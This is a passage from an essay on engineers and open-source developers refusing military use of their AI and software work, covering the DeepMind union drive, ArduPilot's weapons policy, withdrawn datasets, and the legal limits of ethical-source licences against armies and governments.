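Staff at DeepMind's London office are trying to make refusal depend less on individual courage. In early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) there voted by 98%, in a members-only vote, to ask Google to recognise their union. Their demands include an end to military use of Google's AI by the United States and Israel, an independent ethics body, and a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

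CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) says management rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. As of 1 December, the office's 1,200 employees were due to vote soon. If more vote yes than no, the union will negotiate for all of them.

A union victory would not guarantee a right to refuse. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's lawyers think employees may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts they work on. Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* quotes the company similarly describing the union's request as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday".

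Even if the union won the right to refuse projects, it would be of little use in some jobs. If Google assigned an engineer to a drone swarm, she could ask for other work. But an engineer who makes Gemini better at reading images has no military project to refuse, because the Pentagon uses the same models as everyone else. To keep her new work away from the military, she would have to stop improving Gemini. The union's campaign includes plans for similar "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products.

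A strike would avoid another weakness of individual refusal. If one engineer declines a project and her manager gives it to a colleague, she avoids taking part but the military still gets the same product. Steinhorn's interviewees argue that DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and that AI models need constant maintenance. They are union supporters and one former employee, so they have reason to sound confident, and their claims remain untested at Google.

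### Refusing to help

Volunteers who maintain open-source software usually have no employer to strike against, but they can decide whom to advise, which features to accept and what to allow on their forum. The developers of ArduPilot, the free autopilot, voted some years ago not to involve the project in weapons. Their code of conduct commits them not to knowingly support or facilitate the weaponising of systems that use ArduPilot, and they decline to discuss military uses.

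This policy has limits because ArduPilot's code is public and anyone may run it. A team member explained these limits in a forum thread, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?* He accepted that ArduPilot was being used as a weapon in numerous conflicts, and said the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise such uses.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones smuggled close to them. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the drones flew on ArduPilot and that the attack destroyed a third of Russia's long-range bombers, close to what Ukraine claimed. American officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Chris Anderson, who founded ArduPilot, responded online, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy". He sounded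 amazed, but it is not clear from the comment whether he approved.

Claims that these drones were fully autonomous are unsubstantiated. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the operation involved 117 drones and as many operators. Ukraine's security service said that software could keep a drone on its planned route and complete the attack if it lost its signal, but that is different from choosing a target. The attack targeted aircraft that Russia had used to bomb Ukraine, so on most views of just defence it was not a misuse. It still shows that an armed force can use ArduPilot in a major operation against its developers' wishes.

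Maintainers who refuse to help a weapons developer can delay its work by roughly the time their help would have saved. If a maintainer's answers could save the Ukrainian firm ZIR System five days in fitting its ArduPilot-based kit to a new type of drone, her refusal to answer would delay each new type by at most five days. The delay would be even shorter for an army that hires its own ArduPilot expert.

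Refusing to help does more to keep a maintainer from being complicit than to keep the maintainer's work out of weapons. ArduPilot's rule forbids the kind of help that made the maintainer in the tracker example complicit, but it does not stop the developers from improving the public version, which weapon makers also use.

The rule is hard to apply when a peaceful feature has an obvious military use. One forum member wrote that he had always "cringed a bit" at ArduPilot's support for dropping bags of flour or fruit from the air, because aiming a bag involves the same calculation as aiming a bomb, and that he had become selective about whom he helped. The team member also noted that the line between search-and-rescue equipment and a weapon can be thin. A maintainer who refused every such feature would have to turn away people who drop medicine or life jackets.

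A ban on military discussion can also keep developers from learning about dangerous faults. Suppose a soldier finds that a certain setting makes damaged drones fly on into a town instead of landing in a field. If he cannot report this on the forum, the developers may never fix it. Projects could avoid this problem by refusing to help anyone build or improve a weapon, while accepting private reports of faults that endanger bystanders. Fixing the drone fault might make the weapon slightly more attractive to buyers, but it would mainly protect people in the town.

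### Taking back a dataset or a library

In 2019 several institutions withdrew image datasets after the artist Adam Harvey and the programmer Jules LaPlace investigated who was using them. Duke University took down DukeMTMC, which contained more than two million frames of people walking across its campus. Researchers had used it to train software to follow pedestrians from one camera to the next. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, about ten million pictures of nearly 100,000 people. Stanford withdrew Brainwash, a set of webcam images from a San Francisco café, which Harvey and LaPlace had found researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology using to study how to detect people.

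The main complaint in these cases was that the people pictured had not agreed to be included. Military use made the complaint more serious, but the datasets' creators were not taking a general stand against autonomous weapons.

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M or a third face dataset that was still available. Researchers had used the two withdrawn datasets hundreds of times in papers published months after the withdrawals. Copies were still on file-sharing sites, and other people had made cleaned or relabelled versions that the original creators did not control. Models trained on the pictures were also available, and deleting a picture does not change the weights of a model already trained on it.

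The count ended in 2021, so it can't show how much of this use continues. It also covers only published papers, and weapons firms don't need to publish. Academic rules have tightened since then. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tells authors not to use datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them. That gives university researchers a reason to switch datasets, but a drone maker with an old copy can ignore the rule.

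Withdrawing software can disrupt the programs that depend on it, because many programs download their components again each time a developer builds them. In September 2019, the programmer Seth Vargo learned that Chef, a software company he had once worked for, was selling to the American immigration agency ICE. He deleted a free add-on he had written for Chef's product, and some of the company's customers' systems stopped working. Chef restored the code from a copy within hours, but the deletion had helped start a dispute over the ICE contract. A few days later, after protests from its own staff and others, Chef said it would let the contract expire.

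This case did not involve weapons, and a weapons firm would probably be harder to embarrass. It would also be harder to disrupt, because a drone carries its own copy of the software and a careful firm stores the versions it depends on.

A few developers have gone further than deleting their work. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the maintainer of node-ipc, a popular JavaScript package, added code that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. The code could destroy the files of a hospital clerk or an opponent of the war as easily as those of a soldier. This is a strong objection to sabotaging public components, even for someone who thinks that sabotaging a weapon would be justified.

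Withholding a dataset or model works best before anyone else has a copy. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers already tolerate withholding some kinds of work. In their survey, 84% said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. The creator of a pedestrian dataset could publish her paper but give the images only to people who explain how they plan to use them. Some would lie, and students without an academic address might have trouble getting access, but she would know whom she had given the images to and could warn them of mistakes in the labels.

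### What the refusals changed

| Who refused | Ended a contract | Delayed the technology | Changed norms | Kept the refusers out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | None at stake | No sign of it | Gave later scientists an example | From new missile work |
| Redmon | None at stake | By months at most | Started a debate among vision researchers | From later versions of YOLO |
| Google staff, 2018 | Yes | Perhaps briefly | Yes, until 2025 | From Maven, but not from TensorFlow |
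| Google staff, 2026 | No | No sign of it | Too early to tell | Only those who left |
| ArduPilot's developers | None at stake | By the time their help would have saved | Within the project | From direct help to weapon makers |
| Creators of withdrawn datasets | None at stake | No sign of it | Yes, in academic publishing | From handing out more copies |

The refusals in the table were much better at keeping people out of military work than at preventing the work itself. How much that matters depends on one's view of complicity. For Kutz, leaving matters because the person no longer intends to take part. Glover would ask what the person does afterwards, since an engineer who quits and designs better drones for firefighters does more good than one who quits and does nothing.

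Resigning doesn't withdraw an engineer's past work. Turner's improvements to Google's models, if they are still in use, help the Pentagon as much as they did before he left. He did not know about the agreement when he made most of them, so he has the same excuse as the volunteer. An engineer who kept working for a year after the agreement before leaving could not use that excuse for the final year.

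Norms are the hardest effect to judge. Employees could hold Google to its promise not to build AI for weapons from June 2018 until the company removed it in February 2025. Turner points out that Hassabis, who had signed the same 2018 pledge as Dean, co-wrote the announcement that removed the promise. A company's principles can therefore restrain it for a while, but its leaders can drop them when they choose, unless a contract or a law makes that harder.

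Contracts that never happened are also easy to miss. Nolan reports that Maven made Google wary of defence projects for years. A company that quietly decides not to bid leaves no resignation or petition to count, so a list of famous protests probably understates what they achieved. The list may also overstate their effect, because newspapers rarely report on engineers who leave over a contract without saying why.

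### The case against refusing

The most common objection is that refusal leaves weapons work to less scrupulous people. Maven went to Palantir, whose chief executive, Alex Karp, has no doubts about doing such work. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and Nicholas Zamiska argue that software engineers owe help to the country that made their success possible, and that its adversaries will build AI weapons whether or not those engineers help. This argument could be correct even though Karp profits from it.

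One objection to refusal is that a careful engineer who stays can make a weapon safer. If everyone who worries about minibuses leaves a drone firm, there may be nobody left to insist on testing the detector on minibuses. George, the chemist in Bernard Williams' thought experiment, faced a version of this problem. The objection is weaker when the engineer has no power to insist on anything. Turner stayed, argued and took a written proposal to the head of the laboratory, and Google signed the contract anyway. The withdrawal from the drone contest suggests that staying can sometimes work, but Bloomberg's records do not show how much any employee's objections contributed to it.

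An engineer may justify staying on a project by saying that her replacement would be less careful. She can test this justification by asking what she has changed in the past year. If she has stopped a release or added a test, she has some reason to stay, but the justification fails if she has only written memos that nobody answered.

This argument applies less well to the maintainer of a public software library. If she refuses to help a drone firm, she leaves no vacancy there. She also gives up little influence over the weapon, since the firm never had to follow her advice.

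The other objection is that a country under attack needs weapons, and that people who refuse to build them leave others to face the attacker alone. A poster on the ArduPilot forum defended people who had used the software to protect civilians, writing that they too had a right to freedom and sovereignty. Protesters at Google had asked what would happen if their work took lives. Robert Work, who set up Project Maven as deputy defence secretary, made a similar point to the forum poster's in 2018 by asking what would happen if that work saved lives.

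A project that refuses to help either side in a war hurts the side with fewer substitutes more, even if the refusal looks neutral. Ukrainian firms rely heavily on open-source software, and it is not clear how much Russian firms do. If Russian state laboratories can write what they need and a small Ukrainian firm can't, a rule against helping any army mostly affects the Ukrainian firm. But a project that chose sides would need some way to decide which wars are just, and its developers may come from countries that disagree.

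These objections count more against people who refuse all military work than against those who refuse only particular terms. Turner's proposal would have let Google sell AI to the Pentagon under specified limits and with outside checks. Similarly, an engineer could agree to build a drone that attacks tanks an operator has selected, but refuse to build one that selects targets without an operator. She would still be helping her country defend itself, but she would have to accept that an enemy might field a faster weapon that has no operator.

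## Licences that forbid harmful uses

A contributor who objects only to some uses of her work can publish it under an ethical-source licence, a copyright licence that lets others use the work but forbids named harmful uses. If this succeeds, the rangers can keep using their detector and the weapons firm has to find another. For AI models, people often call this a behavioural-use licence.

None of the public tools in Voron came with such a ban. OpenCV, CVAT and PyTorch have permissive licences, which require little more than keeping the copyright notice. Ultralytics publishes its detectors under the AGPL, which allows any use but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer recipients the source code. It also sells a separate licence to companies that want to keep their code secret, so a weapons firm that buys one has to give Ultralytics a name.

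### How a licence condition works

Copyright law gives a program's author the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it. A licence gives others permission to do so. Some of its terms are conditions, which limit that permission, so a firm that copies the program in breach of a condition infringes copyright. Other terms are covenants, or promises, and the author can sue over a broken promise only for breach of contract.

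Damages for breach of contract generally cover only the author's actual loss, and an author who gives her code away may have lost no money. If she sues for copyright infringement instead, she can ask a court to stop the copying, and in the United States she may be able to claim the infringer's profits or up to $150,000 per work. She can also sue people who never made a contract with her, such as a drone maker that got her code from somebody else.

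The leading American case on free software is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source project whose software programs the chips in model locomotives. He accused Matthew Katzer, who sold a rival program, of using the project's files without the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that the licence required. A trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract and refused to order Katzer to stop. The Federal Circuit overturned that decision. The licence gave permission "provided that" users met its terms, and under California law those words usually create a condition. The appeal judges added that authors who charge nothing can still have an economic interest in their terms, because credit brings them users and collaborators. They sent the case back to the trial judge to decide whether to grant the order.

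The Organization for Ethical Source, which publishes the best-known licence that forbids harmful uses, says that no court has tested it. Lin and Moon, writing in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021), called the enforceability of open-source licences uncertain because there had "yet to be a judicial ruling for a license violation claim". That is a fair description of licences that forbid harmful uses, but it is wrong about open-source licences in general, because Jacobsen won such a ruling in 2008.

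A later case suggests why a ban on use may be harder to enforce than a duty to give credit. The game company Blizzard forbade players of World of Warcraft to use bots, and a firm called MDY sold a bot that played the early levels for them. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that these players had broken a promise but had not infringed copyright. Breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the forbidden act involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. The judges used the example of a licence to make one copy of a book on condition that the reader skips the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but reading the last ten pages would not, because copyright does not cover reading. The judges feared that without this limit, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement by forbidding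 it in a licence.

Copyright does not cover killing either, so an army that only runs a detector is in much the same position as the players who used the bot. The weapons firm is easier to sue because it copies the detector onto every drone, adapts it and sells the result. A contributor would therefore do better to write "you may copy and modify this software provided that you do not build it into a weapon" than "you may not attack people with this software". A judge might still decide that the contributor really objects to the killing rather than the copying. The ruling binds only federal courts in the western United States, and a Ukrainian or Russian court would apply its own law.

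### A defensive drone under five licences

Suppose a company fine-tunes a public vision model on pictures of armoured vehicles and puts it in attack drones. It sells the drones to a country that says it will use them only against invaders. The model's licence determines whether the company may do this.

Ethical Source's *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021) takes its standards from human-rights agreements, and its basic text forbids users to infringe anyone's right to life "without lawful cause". The law of armed conflict allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, so a lawful defence would not break this term, but a deliberate attack on a civilian minibus would. Unless a court has already ruled on the violation, the user has 30 days after a complaint to remedy it, although a death cannot be remedied.

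Authors can add a licence module that excludes any entity that conducts military activities, along with its agents. This would exclude the army whatever its reasons for fighting. Jaeger and Geiger object in *Civil Software Licenses* that the module does not restrict building weapons. The drone company could also argue that it is the army's supplier, not its agent.

The *Do No Harm License* (2018), from the charity software company Raisely, excludes organisations and products that promote, lobby for or earn most of their income from listed activities, including warfare and weapons manufacturing. The list also includes violence, except where it is "required to protect public safety", but has no such exception for warfare. The drone company therefore could not use the model, even for a just defence. A carmaker that earned 5% of its income from the same drones might be allowed to use it, if it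 did not also promote them.

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are a family of behavioural-use licences for AI. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compared seven behavioural-use licences. Some had military clauses, including the licence for GRID, a robotics platform. BigScience OpenRAIL, the licence of the language model BLOOM, forbids users to break national or international law but has no clause on weapons, so the company could build its drone if the army's use was lawful.

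Meta's policy for Llama 4, a family of models it released in 2025 for anyone to download, forbids military use and has no exception for defence, but Meta can make exceptions itself. In November 2024 it opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors, including Anduril and Lockheed Martin, and it later added several allied countries. An army's access therefore depends more on Meta's approval than on whether its war is just. Llama 4 is far too large for a small drone's computer, but the drone's maker might want to use it to label footage.

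Jaeger and Geiger, of the University of Tübingen, wrote their Civil Clause to keep software out of weapons. It also forbids use by entities "legally authorized to initiate force against persons", which covers armies, police forces and private security companies. They exclude whole institutions because a surveillance drone can find targets without being a weapon. The clause clearly forbids the defensive drone, but it also affects many peaceful users. In a country where wildlife rangers may use force against poachers, it could bar the rangers who asked for the volunteer's patch from using the detector.

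The table compares the defensive strike with two other uses by the same army.

| Licence | Lawful strike on an invading tank | Deliberate attack on a minibus | Finding landmines from the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocratic, basic text | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Hippocratic with military module | Forbidden to the army, perhaps not to its supplier | Forbidden | Forbidden to the army |
| Do No Harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden to the army |
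| BigScience OpenRAIL | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Llama 4 | Forbidden unless Meta agrees | Forbidden | Forbidden unless Meta agrees |
| Civil Clause | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A contributor who objects only to war crimes might choose the basic text of the Hippocratic License. Jaeger and Geiger think such terms add little, because the law already forbids war crimes. But the licence also tries to give victims a right to sue users who break its standards. The family's relatives might try to use that right against the weapons firm, though the licence's publisher admits that some clauses are more experimental than others.

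These clauses do little to reduce a contributor's share of the blame. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a ban is evidence that she does not share a wrongdoer's purpose, but it does not make her contribution any smaller. If she learns that a firm is ignoring the ban and still fixes bugs for it, she is as complicit as she would be without the ban.

### Could licences help regulate autonomous weapons?

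Lin and Moon took up this question because export controls work poorly on software, which a developer can copy or change after a sale. They studied the Do No Harm License, the Hippocratic License and the Anti-996 License, which targets companies that make programmers work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. None had been widely adopted. Do No Harm had never reached a stable version, and Raisely still describes it as a draft. Only small projects used Anti-996, and the Hippocratic License listed about 20 projects.

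From these failures Lin and Moon drew three criteria for a licence that could support a ban on autonomous weapons:

- Legal professionals write it in clear and specific language.
- A credible source confirms that it is enforceable.
- The open-source community supports it cohesively.

They thought the first two were probably achievable and the third was the hardest, because many open-source developers want their community to stay out of politics. Support for such licences can fail quickly. In August 2018 one of the maintainers of Lerna, a tool for managing JavaScript projects, changed its licence to exclude companies that worked with the American immigration agency ICE, and the project reversed the change within days.

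The second criterion may be harder to meet than Lin and Moon suggest, given the Ninth Circuit's ruling on bots. No licence clearly meets the first criterion for weapons. A lawyer wrote version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License, but its terms are very broad. The Civil Clause is short and specific, but Jaeger and Geiger say they are not lawyers.

Community support would also have to be almost complete. A weapons firm needs only one good detector without a ban. If there are ten, and each has an 80% chance of adopting a ban independently of the others, the chance that all ten do so is

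0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Jaeger and Geiger argue that licences could at least raise the cost of autonomous weapons and so slow their development. That is plausible for a large defence contractor, whose lawyers check the licence of every component, but much less so for a militia. A widely adopted ban might therefore hinder the more law-abiding weapon makers most.

### How many models have a weapons ban

Behavioural-use licences are far more common now than when Lin and Moon wrote, at least for AI models. The first three counts below come from McDuff and colleagues' 2024 study of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The last comes from *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025).

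| Date | Models under RAIL | Share of models with any licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| May 2025 | About 78,000 | 12.1% |

The figure of about 40,000 for behavioural-use licences, still quoted in 2025, dates from the end of 2023. By May 2025 the number had almost doubled, but their share had halved because developers were publishing models under ordinary open-source licences even faster. The comparison is rough, since the 2025 study may have counted some behavioural-use licences that the earlier one kept separate.

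Very few of these models are likely to matter for weapons. In the 2024 study, text-to-image models, which are of little use to a drone, had such licences most often, largely because the popular Stable Diffusion had one. A RAIL licence may also lack a weapons clause, as BigScience OpenRAIL does.

McDuff and colleagues also ran a website where developers could build a licence by choosing clauses from a list. In 14 months people made 308 licences, and clauses on warfare and on injury or death were among the least popular. The researchers suspect that most users were thinking of text generators and found it hard to imagine one hurting anybody. Some of the licences were for vision software, including projects to detect killer whales and salmon. The developers who made these licences are in much the same position as the volunteer. Nobody has published a count of vision models with a weapons ban,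 so 78,000 is best treated as an upper limit, with the true number far below it.

Developers also change their minds about use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek put them on its V3 model but released its next well-known model, R1, under the permissive MIT licence. Stable Diffusion's licence changed from a behavioural-use one to an open-source one and back again.

Even an author whose licence clearly bans use in weapons would struggle to find out who was breaking it. McDuff and colleagues found a severe lack of tools for checking how people use a licensed model. They suggest hidden marks in a model's output, among other methods. Such marks could help trace a fake photograph posted online, but the output of a drone's detector isn't published, so the author would probably need the files from a captured drone.

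### Freedom 0 and the ethical-source reply

Many developers think a licence that forbids weapons is wrong in principle because it conflicts with Freedom 0, which the deepfake developers cited. Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, defended Freedom 0 in a 2012 essay, *Why Programs Must Not Limit the Freedom to Run Them*. He compares a program to a pen. Someone could use a pen to write orders for torture, he says, but its maker should not have the power to control what people write with it. He adds that people disagree deeply about which activities are wrong, and that if every author added conditions, a system built from many programs would be subject to all of them. He also thinks that restricting use stretches copyright law dangerously, and asks whether readers would want similar conditions on books, which is close to the Ninth Circuit's point about the last ten pages.

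The Open Source Definition, which most developers use to decide what counts as open source, forbids licences to discriminate against people, groups or "fields of endeavor". Bruce Perens, who wrote the rule, explains in *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work* that he saw the need for it because of an earlier licence, which barred the South African police from using a circuit-design program. Perens wrote in 1999 that the ban had a laudable aim under apartheid but made little sense once apartheid had ended, and that people who adapted the program still had to pass it on. A ban on one country's army could likewise outlast the bad government that prompted it.

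The same principle now applies to AI. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) says that the influential Open Source AI Definition requires that people be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission.

The Organization for Ethical Source accepts that its licence is not open source by this definition. It argues that developers should look beyond their own and their users' freedom and consider the people the software affects most. Jaeger and Geiger make the same argument about weapons, since one purpose of a weapon is to take away somebody's freedom or life. Freedom 0 covers only people who run the software, so it protects the detector's operator but not the passengers in the minibus.

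The organisation answers the objection that ethics varies from person to person by saying that it took its standards from agreements that most countries accept. This defends the basic text well but the optional modules poorly, since they cover subjects ranging from fossil-fuel companies to the targets of a boycott of Israel. Authors can combine the 16 modules to produce 65,536 (2¹⁶) different versions of the licence. Stallman's worry about combined bans is reasonable when a program may depend on hundreds of libraries.

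His comparison with a pen is strong for a library that does arithmetic, but weaker for one that keeps a moving car in the centre of a picture, because far fewer people need that library and a larger share of them may want to attack the car. Freedom 0 also doesn't show that a contributor wrongs anyone by forbidding weapons. She could have kept her code to herself, and publishing it with a ban still gives rangers and drivers something they would not otherwise have.

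The practical problem is harder to dismiss. Jaeger and Geiger concede that their clause conflicts with the GPL, the best-known free-software licence, which lets recipients disregard any added restrictions. ArduPilot uses the GPL, so to forbid weapons its developers would have to get permission from every copyright holder or replace the work of anyone who refused. This is one reason they rely instead on declining to help with weapons.

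### What a ban does not cover

A ban added to a licence does not apply to versions already released. The Organization for Ethical Source tells authors that they can change their licence, but people who already have the software keep it on the old terms. Under most open-source licences, those people can also go on copying and improving it. Redmon could not have withdrawn permission to use the first three versions of YOLO, even if he had published a fourth with a weapons ban.

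Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. A firm that reads a paper on object detection can write its own program to implement the method. Redmon wrote YOLO in C, and Ultralytics later wrote its own version for PyTorch. In the earlier example of the researcher with a defence grant, no copyright licence could have stopped the foreign drone firm from using the method in her paper, though a patent might have.

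Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, make this kind of rewriting much cheaper. In the 1980s, companies legally copied the IBM PC's basic software by having one team describe what it did and another write new code from the description. A firm could now give both jobs to agents. But if the second agent was trained on the original code, it might reproduce parts of it closely enough to infringe copyright. Jaeger and Geiger say it is unresolved whether a language model is itself a derivative work of the software it was trained on.

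A pretrained model may have even less protection than code. American copyright law protects only what humans create, and a training program sets a model's weights. The law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that weights are largely not copyrightable. If they are right, a model licence is at best a contract, and a drone maker that got the model from someone else may never have agreed to it.

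A ban therefore delays the firm by at most the time its quickest workaround takes. If switching to a rival detector would take one week, updating an old version two weeks, and having agents write a new one three weeks, the ban delays the firm by at most a week.

### Why dataset terms get lost

Dataset creators also often do not own the pictures in their datasets. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) explains that in some jurisdictions people who compile a dataset gain rights in its arrangement, but not the right to change the licence of its contents. The organisers of COCO, for example, could set terms for their labels but not for other people's Flickr photographs. Some datasets, such as LAION, which is used to train image models, contain only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images from those addresses.

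Photographers' own licence terms aren't reliably followed either. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that 69% of the pictures in MegaFace, a face dataset, had licences that prohibited commercial use. Companies still obtained the dataset, and its creators had no ready way to enforce the restriction. Some of those companies may have used it only for research, but outsiders couldn't easily check.

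Records of permissions also get lost as people copy and combine data. Baack and colleagues note that a web page may link to a licence without making clear whether it covers the article, one photograph or both, and that no automated method can determine which. Suppose the creator of a pedestrian dataset forbids military use. A student merges her pictures with two other collections, redraws the bounding boxes and posts the result under a permissive licence. The student had no right to remove her ban, but a drone firm that downloads the merged set may never learn of it. If the firm then trains a detector and deletes the pictures, its drones will carry no copy of her work, and she would have to persuade a court that the detector's weights are an adaptation of her photographs.

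## Enforcing restrictions against states

Suppose an author writes a detector herself and publishes it on condition that nobody copies it into a weapon, and a court would treat a breach of that condition as copyright infringement. She can probably stop a firm that builds armed drones for private buyers from using it. To stop an army, she has to discover and prove the use, find a court that can hear the case, overcome the state's immunity from lawsuits, and obtain an order that makes the army stop.

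The table shows how far an American author would probably get against three governments.

| Step | Her own government | An allied government | A hostile government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out | Hard, because military software is usually secret | Hard, for the same reason | Possible if somebody captures a weapon and publishes its contents |
| Prove it | Records may be incomplete or secret | Most records are abroad | She needs files from the wreck |
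| Find a court | The Court of Federal Claims | Usually that country's own courts | That country's courts, which may not treat her fairly |
| Overcome immunity | Possible, but only for money | Depends on that country's law | Unlikely anywhere |
| Stop the use | Impossible through a copyright suit | Depends on that country's law | Practically impossible |

### Finding out and proving it

The author may find it easier to learn about a hostile army's use of her detector than about her own army's. Ukrainian investigators take Russian drones apart and publish lists of the hardware, and they could also list any software they manage to read. Nobody does this with American drones for the American public. She may be most likely to learn of her own army's use from an employee who discloses it, a research paper, or a careless question on the project's forum.

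An author who sues her own government can ask for its records. The government can resist by invoking the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In *Crater v. Lucent*, a small company accused Lucent of misusing its design for an underwater fibre-optic coupling in secret government work. A trial judge dismissed the company's trade-secret and contract claims. In 2005, appeal judges upheld the government's right to withhold the secret evidence, but they revived the claims because the record did not yet show whether the case could go on without it. The government could likewise refuse to tell an author which detector runs on a classified drone, and she may have no other way to prove her case.

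### Section 1498 and the price of ignoring a licence

The American government seemed to be immune from copyright suits until 1960, when Congress allowed them on restrictive terms. Under section 1498 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*, an owner's only remedy when the government infringes her copyright is to sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". She cannot recover for infringements that occurred more than three years before she sued. The section also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, which could rule out claims over copies that soldiers make at an overseas base.

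The federal procurement rule *27.201-1 General* adds that no injunction is available, so a judge cannot order the army to delete the detector. KEI's *Willam Patry on U.S. government use of copyrighted works* quotes Patry, a copyright lawyer, as saying that owners cannot recover attorney's fees either. An author who wins her case might therefore still lose money.

Bitmanagement, a small German company, spent more than eight years pursuing such a claim over the U.S. Navy's use of its 3D graphics viewer. The Navy used the software to display its bases. In 2008 it bought 100 licences, each for one computer. In 2012 Bitmanagement and the Navy agreed that the Navy could install the program on any number of computers as long as no more than 20 people used it at once. A tracking program called Flexera was supposed to enforce the limit.

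From 2013 the Navy made the software available on more than 429,000 computers, but the tracking program, Flexera, failed to limit the number of users. Bitmanagement sued in 2016 and lost at trial because the judge found that the Navy had an implied licence to make the copies. The Federal Circuit reversed the decision in 2021. Justia's *Bitmanagement Software GMBH v. United States* (2021) explains that the implied licence depended on working Flexera tracking, so the Navy's failure to provide it made the copying an infringement. The ruling is encouraging for people who write ethical-source licences, because it shows that a licence condition can bind even the American military.

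The compensation was less encouraging. Bitmanagement asked for $200 for every copy:

429,567 × $200 = $85,913,400

The trial judge instead estimated what the two sides would have agreed to in 2013 if they had negotiated a licence for the Navy's actual use. He decided on 597 licences for individual users at $200 each and 100 licences for simultaneous use at $350 each:

(597 × $200) + (100 × $350) = $154,400

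The award came to about 36 cents per copy. The Federal Circuit upheld it in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025). Bitmanagement was in poor financial condition in 2013, and some potential customers were considering a free alternative, so the judge thought the Navy would have had the stronger bargaining position.

The Navy had logs of its own use for only two of the three years in question, and only for use with one Navy platform. The judge filled the gap with the number of users from the busier of the two recorded years. A drone that works without a network connection may keep no such logs, and any records it does keep may be destroyed with it.

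This method assumes that the two sides would have reached a deal, so it suits a company that wanted to sell more licences but not an author who would have refused the army at any price. A judge might look at what similar detectors cost and award her a few thousand dollars. She could ask for statutory damages instead, but section 1498 guarantees only the minimum, ordinarily $750 per work.

In 1972, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished property rules from liability rules. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must get the owner's consent. A liability rule lets them take it without consent if they pay a price set by a court. Copyright usually gives an author something close to a property rule against a private firm, but section 1498 gives her only a liability rule against the government. The Federal Circuit describes the government as taking "essentially a compulsory,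 non-exclusive license".

Section 1498 also protects contractors who infringe for the government with its authorisation or consent, so the author may be unable to sue the weapons firm instead of the army. According to *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley Rein, the government's consent to copyright infringement is usually implied by a contracting officer's directions. The newsletter describes how Paul and David Arlton, who held a patent on a type of small helicopter drone, sued AeroVironment over the helicopter it helped build for NASA's Mars mission. They lost because the company was working for the government with its consent.

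A contractor may lose the protection by choosing to use somebody else's work when neither the contract nor the government called for it. The protection also doesn't cover drones that the contractor builds for private customers. If the author can show that the contractor sells those too, she may be able to get an injunction against that part of its business.

A technical lock is no more reliable than a licence. An Air Force sergeant named Davenport wrote a program in his own time and gave it an expiry date. According to Filewrapper's *Federal Circuit addresses scope of immunity waiver for copyright and DMCA claims* (2008), the Air Force refused to buy a licence and hired the contractor SAIC, which altered the program to keep it working. The company that had acquired Davenport's rights sued, but the courts dismissed the case because the government had not waived its immunity. Section 1498,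 which waives immunity for copyright claims, excludes employees who were in a position to influence the government's use of their work. Congress had never allowed anyone to sue the government for breaking a digital lock.

Even a case that gets past these obstacles can take years, during which an army could replace the software several times. Geospatial Technology Associates sued the Army, the Air Force and other agencies over its software in March 2016. Crowell & Moring's *Contractor's Copyright Infringement Claims Raise Issues That "Must be Addressed at Trial"* (2024) reports that eight years later a judge refused to dismiss the claims and said they had to go to trial.

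### Suing another government

Australia's rule on government use is in some ways broader than the American one. Under section 183 of its Copyright Act 1968, the government and anyone it authorises in writing may use a copyright work "for the services of the Commonwealth" without infringing. The government owes the owner payment on terms that they agree or that a tribunal sets. It must normally tell the owner about the use, but not if this would be against the public interest. The section also covers goods that Australia supplies for another country's defence under an agreement between the two governments. Australia could therefore lawfully supply an ally with drones that contain an author's code without telling her, though it would still owe her payment.

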